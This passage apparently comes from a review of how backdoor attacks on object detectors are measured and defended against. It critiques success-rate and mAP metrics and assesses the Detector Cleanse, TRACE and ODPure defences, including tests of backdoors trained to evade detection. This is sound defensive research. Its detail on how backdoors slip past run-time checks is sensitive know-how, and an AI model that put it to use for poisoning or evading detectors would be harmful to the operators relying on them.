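The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the intended effect occurs, but papers count different things as cases. Chan and colleagues count boxes with a confidence and an IoU above 0.5. *CIS-BA* counts video frames. Dunnett and colleagues count objects, and treat an object as disappeared if the detector no longer finds it under its correct class at an IoU of 0.5.

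Under that last rule, a box whose IoU has dropped to 0.45 counts as a disappearance, although an operator would still see a box on the pedestrian. An ordinary miss could also count as a success. The remedy is to also report a clean detector's "success rate" on the same triggered images. Chan and colleagues did this for their disappearance attack and got less than 5%, so their trigger was not simply covering people up.

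An ASR also applies only to triggers of the size tested. Dunnett and colleagues repeated Cheng and colleagues' clean-label disappearance attack on Faster R-CNN. It succeeded in 61.8% of cases when the patch was always the same size as in training, but in only 38.2% when the patch was scaled to the object.

### How mAP misleads on triggered images

Many papers also report mAP on triggered images, a score that depends on which labels the evaluator uses. A low score is meant to show that the attack worked. For Chan and colleagues' regional misclassification backdoor in Faster R-CNN, the same detected boxes on triggered COCO images had an mAP@0.5 of 56.7 against the attacker's labels, in which every object is a "person", and 5.3 against the true labels.

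The choice of labels may also explain an odd result in the paper by Zeng and colleagues. Their disappearance backdoor hid 96.5% of people from YOLOv5 on VOC, yet mAP fell only from 72.0 to 71.6, which they take as a sign of how hard the attack is to detect. But if AP for "person" had been about average, losing nearly all the people should have lowered mAP by about 3.5 points, even averaged over 20 classes. They probably scored the output against labels that left the people out. To show what an operator faces, the evaluator should use the true labels and report the AP of the attacked class.

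The trigger can also lower the mAP of a clean detector. In *Detector Collapse*, a clean Faster R-CNN lost 4.2 points when the patch covered 1/64 of each image. In the same paper, a generation backdoor reduced mAP on triggered images from 36.2 to 17.0. False boxes of one class can lower mAP by at most 1.25 points on COCO, and the patch might explain another four. The backdoored detector must have made many other errors to lose the remaining 14 or so points, or the test differed from the usual one. When Zeng and colleagues tested a generation backdoor on COCO with the same type of detector, mAP hardly changed (48.9 before and 49.1 after), although the trigger worked in 95.4% of cases.

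Dunnett and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a low mAP does not prove that objects have disappeared. They compared their attack with that of Luo and colleagues, who shrank the poisoned boxes to zero size and judged success by mAP.

| Detector | Attack | mAP on triggered images | Objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Luo and colleagues | 4.89 | 28.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Luo and colleagues | 3.75 | 44.4% |
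| DINO | Luo and colleagues | 0.19 | 97.9% |
| FCOS | Dunnett and colleagues | 0.26 | 97.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Dunnett and colleagues | 0.07 | 98.5% |
| DINO | Dunnett and colleagues | 0.86 | 97.6% |

With FCOS, the older attack brought mAP below 5, but 71% of the objects still had a correct box. Dunnett and colleagues looked at the images and found duplicate detections and phantom boxes next to the objects. Suppose a class has 100 objects and the detector finds 71 of them, but produces ten false boxes for each correct one at similar confidence. Precision is then 1/11 at every point in the ranking, and AP is about 0.71 × 0.09, or 0.06. Someone who saw only this score might conclude that nearly every object had vanished, but an operator would see a cluster of boxes around most of them.

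The two columns in the table are not strictly comparable. The mAP figures average over stricter IoU thresholds, and they seem to come from images in which every object carries a trigger, while the disappearance rates come from images with only one trigger. Some objects that are still detected when there is one trigger might be missed when there are many. Even so, the gap between the columns is too large to treat mAP as a measure of disappearance.

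### One object with two labels

ASR has the opposite weakness in misclassification attacks, because it counts a success whenever the detector assigns the attacker's class to the object, even if it also assigns the correct class. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class.

Suppose a car with a patch on it drives up to a guarded gate, and the attacker wants the detector to report a "person". The detector returns two boxes that both fit the car well, "person" with confidence 0.93 and "car" with 0.71. NMS usually treats each class separately, so neither box deletes the other. There are four possible results for such a car:

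| Labels on the car | Counts towards ASR | Counts towards TDR |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" only | Yes | No |
| "Person" and "car" | Yes | Yes |
| "Car" only | No | Yes |
| None | No | No |

If the detector labels the car as both a car and a person, the attack is a full success by ASR. It also succeeds in practice if the gate opens whenever the detector reports a person. But a guard watching the screen sees both labels, and a program that counts cars still counts this one. If the system shows only boxes with confidence above 0.8, the guard sees only "person".

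The last row of the table matters as well. ASR records it as a failed attack, although the car has become invisible. An evaluator should therefore report the share of objects in each row. When a paper gives only the two rates, the share with both labels must be at least ASR + TDR − 100%. These are the results on COCO:

| Detector | Attack | ASR | TDR | Minimum share with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
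| FCOS | Chan and colleagues | 99.45% | 75.94% | 75.39% |
| Faster R-CNN | Chan and colleagues | 99.48% | 44.74% | 44.22% |
| DINO | Chan and colleagues | 99.26% | 58.34% | 57.60% |
| FCOS | Dunnett and colleagues | 99.28% | 2.78% | 2.06% |
| Faster R-CNN | Dunnett and colleagues | 99.45% | 3.18% | 2.63% |
| DINO | Dunnett and colleagues | 97.27% | 1.54% | 0% |

The two attacks on FCOS had similar ASRs, but the older one left the correct label on three quarters of the objects. ASR was even more misleading on photographs of real traffic signs. One version of the older attack on Faster R-CNN had an ASR of 97.75% and a TDR of 99.54%, so at least 97% of the signs had both the correct label and the attacker's label.

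Dunnett and colleagues suggest that FCOS and Faster R-CNN keep the correct label because training matches several predictions to each object, whereas DINO's training matches only one. This explanation fits their traffic-sign results but not their COCO results, where DINO kept the correct label more often than Faster R-CNN did.

Their definitions set an IoU threshold but no confidence cut-off, so some of the remaining correct labels might score too low to appear on the operator's screen. An evaluator should repeat the count at the deployed system's cut-off.

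Double labels also give the operator a simple way to spot a possible backdoor. A program can list every pair of boxes that nearly coincide but have different classes. Clean detectors produce some of these pairs, for instance when an object scores similarly as "car" and "truck", so the operator should first record which pairs are normal. A "person" box that nearly coincides with a "car" box would be unusual. This check would miss a backdoor that reliably replaces the label.

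### Detector Cleanse

Run-time checks look for subtler signs. Detector Cleanse, the blending check by Chan and colleagues, uses pieces of 100 clean objects for each predicted box and measures the spread of the class probabilities as entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is low when the detector is sure of one class and high when it spreads its probability across several. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09. Disappearance triggers tend to raise the entropy, while other triggers tend to keep it low. The check flags the picture if any box's average entropy is outside the range $m\pm\Delta$, where $m$ is the normal average, here 0.51.

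Chan and colleagues tested it with Faster R-CNN on 500 clean and 500 triggered VOC images for each effect. Each cell gives the reported rate of missed triggered images, then the rate of false alarms, in per cent:

| Effect | Δ = 0.25 | Δ = 0.30 | Δ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2.7 / 9.8 | 4.1 / 4.9 | 6.3 / 2.4 |
| Regional misclassification | 4.9 / 10.1 | 6.2 / 5.2 | 7.5 / 2.3 |
| Disappearance | 6.3 / 10.2 | 7.7 / 5.0 | 9.0 / 2.4 |

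A wider range causes fewer false alarms but misses more triggers. Global misclassification was the hardest effect to detect.

The false-alarm and miss rates are ambiguous. The paper defines false alarms as a share of the clean images and misses as a share of the triggered ones, but in every cell the two rates and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, this is possible only if both rates are shares of all 1,000 images. For the generation backdoor at the middle setting, the false-alarm rate among clean images would then be 9.8% instead of 4.9%. If the definitions are right, the accuracy for that backdoor should have been 95.5% instead of the reported 91.0%.

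Either rate is too high for continuous use. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so the check would raise about 5,300 or 10,600 false alarms every hour. A busy street would make this worse, because a single unusual box flags the whole picture. If each box had a 5% chance of falling outside the range by accident, independently of the others, a picture with ten boxes would have a 40% chance of a false alarm.

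The check also needs a box to work on. It can catch a disappearance if the object still has a weak box, but not if the object has no box at all, because then there is nothing to blend.

A later retest of Detector Cleanse was much less favourable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, rebuilt it from its description because there was no official code, then tried it on 42 backdoored detectors. Its average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.63 and 0.66 for the six combinations of dataset and architecture. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were around 0.67. A program that flagged every image would get the same F1 score if half of the test images contained a trigger.

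Part of the difference may come from the rebuilt code or the choice of detectors, since the six combinations apparently omitted Faster R-CNN on VOC, which the original test used. The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"*, also objects that Detector Cleanse uses different criteria for different attacks. This seems mistaken, because Chan and colleagues describe a single range for all four effects.

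### TRACE

Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed their own check, TRACE, which needs only the detector's output and some public pictures. It has two parts.

The first part looks for false or mislabelled objects. Ordinary detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a car changes if the road behind it looks more like the sea. A trigger produces its label almost regardless of the surroundings. TRACE faintly blends 30 different backgrounds into the picture, one at a time, and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. It treats an object as suspicious if that confidence varies unusually little.

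Detections of stop signs are also steady, because stop signs all look alike. To avoid flagging them, TRACE compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores close matches.

The second part looks for disappearances, where there may be no box to measure. TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many positions and checks whether the detector finds it. On a clean picture, the detector finds the sign almost everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, its confidence in the sign drops sharply. If the pasted sign covers the trigger, that confidence recovers and the detector may find the hidden object again.

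TRACE combines the two measurements into one score and flags pictures whose score is above a threshold. Across the six combinations of dataset and architecture, its average AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, well above that of Detector Cleanse. It did worst when the trigger was a pair of ordinary objects, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85.

The main results are AUROC and F1 scores, which do not give an operator the false-alarm rate, though it can be roughly estimated from F1. TRACE's F1 on COCO with YOLOv5 was 0.88. If half of the images were triggered and precision and recall were equal, TRACE would have caught 88% of the triggered images and flagged 12% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one frame in 1,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 136 false alarms for every trigger caught.

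Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested detectors trained specifically to escape TRACE. They conclude that TRACE resists such attacks because evading it weakens the backdoor, but their figures only partly support this. At the strongest setting, TRACE's AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, and the backdoors still worked in 58% to 73% of cases. An attacker might accept a weaker backdoor in exchange for making it harder to detect.

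The recommended settings require running the detector 80 extra times per picture, 30 for backgrounds and 50 for pasted signs. For a detector that takes 6.3 milliseconds per run, this adds about half a second. That is too slow to check every frame from a moving car's camera but fast enough to check a sample of frames.

### ODPure

ODPure, which Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to remove the effect of any trigger from every picture instead of raising an alarm. It makes 45 damaged copies of each picture, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. An image-restoration model then repairs the copies, and the detector runs on all of them. ODPure groups the resulting boxes that agree in class and position, and keeps only groups of at least ten. Real objects should still be detected after most kinds of damage, while a trigger's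 effect should appear in only some of the copies.

The table shows how often the backdoors worked before and after this treatment:

| Detector and dataset | Misclassification | Disappearance | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 87.7% → 2.0% | 96.5% → 20.8% | 65.1% → 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 94.6% → 17.4% | 69.3% → 18.9% | 98.4% → 0% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 94.6% → 1.5% | 99.9% → 25.4% | 99.8% → 0% |
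| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 91.9% → 16.3% | 81.7% → 28.0% | 95.4% → 0% |

Generation is the easiest effect to remove, because a false box is kept only if it is detected in enough of the copies. Disappearance is the hardest, and about a fifth to a quarter of the people remained missing. The detector may have missed some of them only because the damage and repair blurred small figures. Running a clean detector through the same process would show how many.

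Zeng and colleagues also tested ODPure against triggers chosen to resist it. They write that ODPure reduced the success of the stronger kind by more than 60%, but the twelve results in their table show reductions of 22% to 56%. In one case, the backdoor still worked 72.6% of the time.

A method that raises no alarms can still make the equivalent of a false alarm if it makes a clean picture worse by deleting a real object or adding a false one. The published mAP after treatment is usually close to the clean score and sometimes higher, but it does not show these errors separately. It can also stay high when many people are missed, because people are only one class in the average. An operator would need a count of objects lost and gained on clean pictures at the working cut-off. With that count, ODPure could also serve as an alarm, since a large disagreement between the original and treated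 outputs would be a reason to look at the frame.

The method is too slow for some uses. It takes about 15 seconds to process one image on an RTX 3090, and a camera records 450 frames in that time. Zeng and colleagues recommend the method for offline audits and similar work, and they hope faster restoration models will make it practical in vehicles.

### Judging a claim to evade defences

Attack papers often end by claiming that existing defences fail against the new attack. *CIS-BA* states that its umbrella backdoor evades three such defences, but the evidence differs greatly between the three.

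| Defence | Evidence in *CIS-BA* | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detector Cleanse | A test on 30 triggered samples | The false-alarm rate, and a test on a trigger it should catch |
| Saliency maps | Example pictures | A measurement, and a comparison with other backdoors |
| Django | An argument | A test |

Detector Cleanse flagged five of the 30 misclassification samples (16.7%) and one of the 30 disappearance samples (3.3%). With so few samples, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 6% to 35% and 0.1% to 17%. They would be wider still if the samples included neighbouring frames of the same video.

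Even the upper limits are low, so the check, as Zhao and colleagues ran it, clearly missed most of the triggers. Whether it failed completely depends on how often it flags clean pictures. If that rate was also about 5% or 10%, the check did little or no better than chance. If it was close to zero, five alarms in 30 would be a weak but real signal. They tried several settings, so an unlucky threshold is less likely to explain the result, but they do not show that their version of the check can catch an ordinary patch. Without that test, a reader cannot rule out a fault in the program.

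Other evidence makes the claim more believable. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran Detector Cleanse on a different backdoor, triggered by a pair of ordinary objects, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. TRACE did better on that backdoor, so a fair test of the umbrella attack today should include TRACE.

Saliency maps colour the parts of a picture that most influenced a prediction, so a trigger may show up as a small, intense spot. *CIS-BA* presents examples in which the influence is instead spread naturally over the person and the umbrella. A few examples cannot show how often an inspector would be misled. A proper test would give inspectors unlabelled maps from clean and backdoored detectors and count how many they identify correctly.

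Zhao and colleagues reason that Django should miss their backdoor because it looks for a small, fixed pattern, while their trigger is a spatial relationship. They do not report running Django on their detectors. Their argument is sensible, but ODSCAN found nearly all the backdoors triggered by a pair of objects, which similar reasoning would have predicted it could not find.

A convincing test would run the published defence on a clean detector and at least two backdoored ones, one with the new trigger and one with an older trigger that the defence should catch. A test of a run-time check would use equal numbers of clean and triggered scenes, with people under umbrellas in one group and beside umbrellas in the other. It would report misses and false alarms separately. If the defence catches the older trigger but misses the new one at the same false-alarm rate, the new backdoor has evaded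 that defence at that setting.
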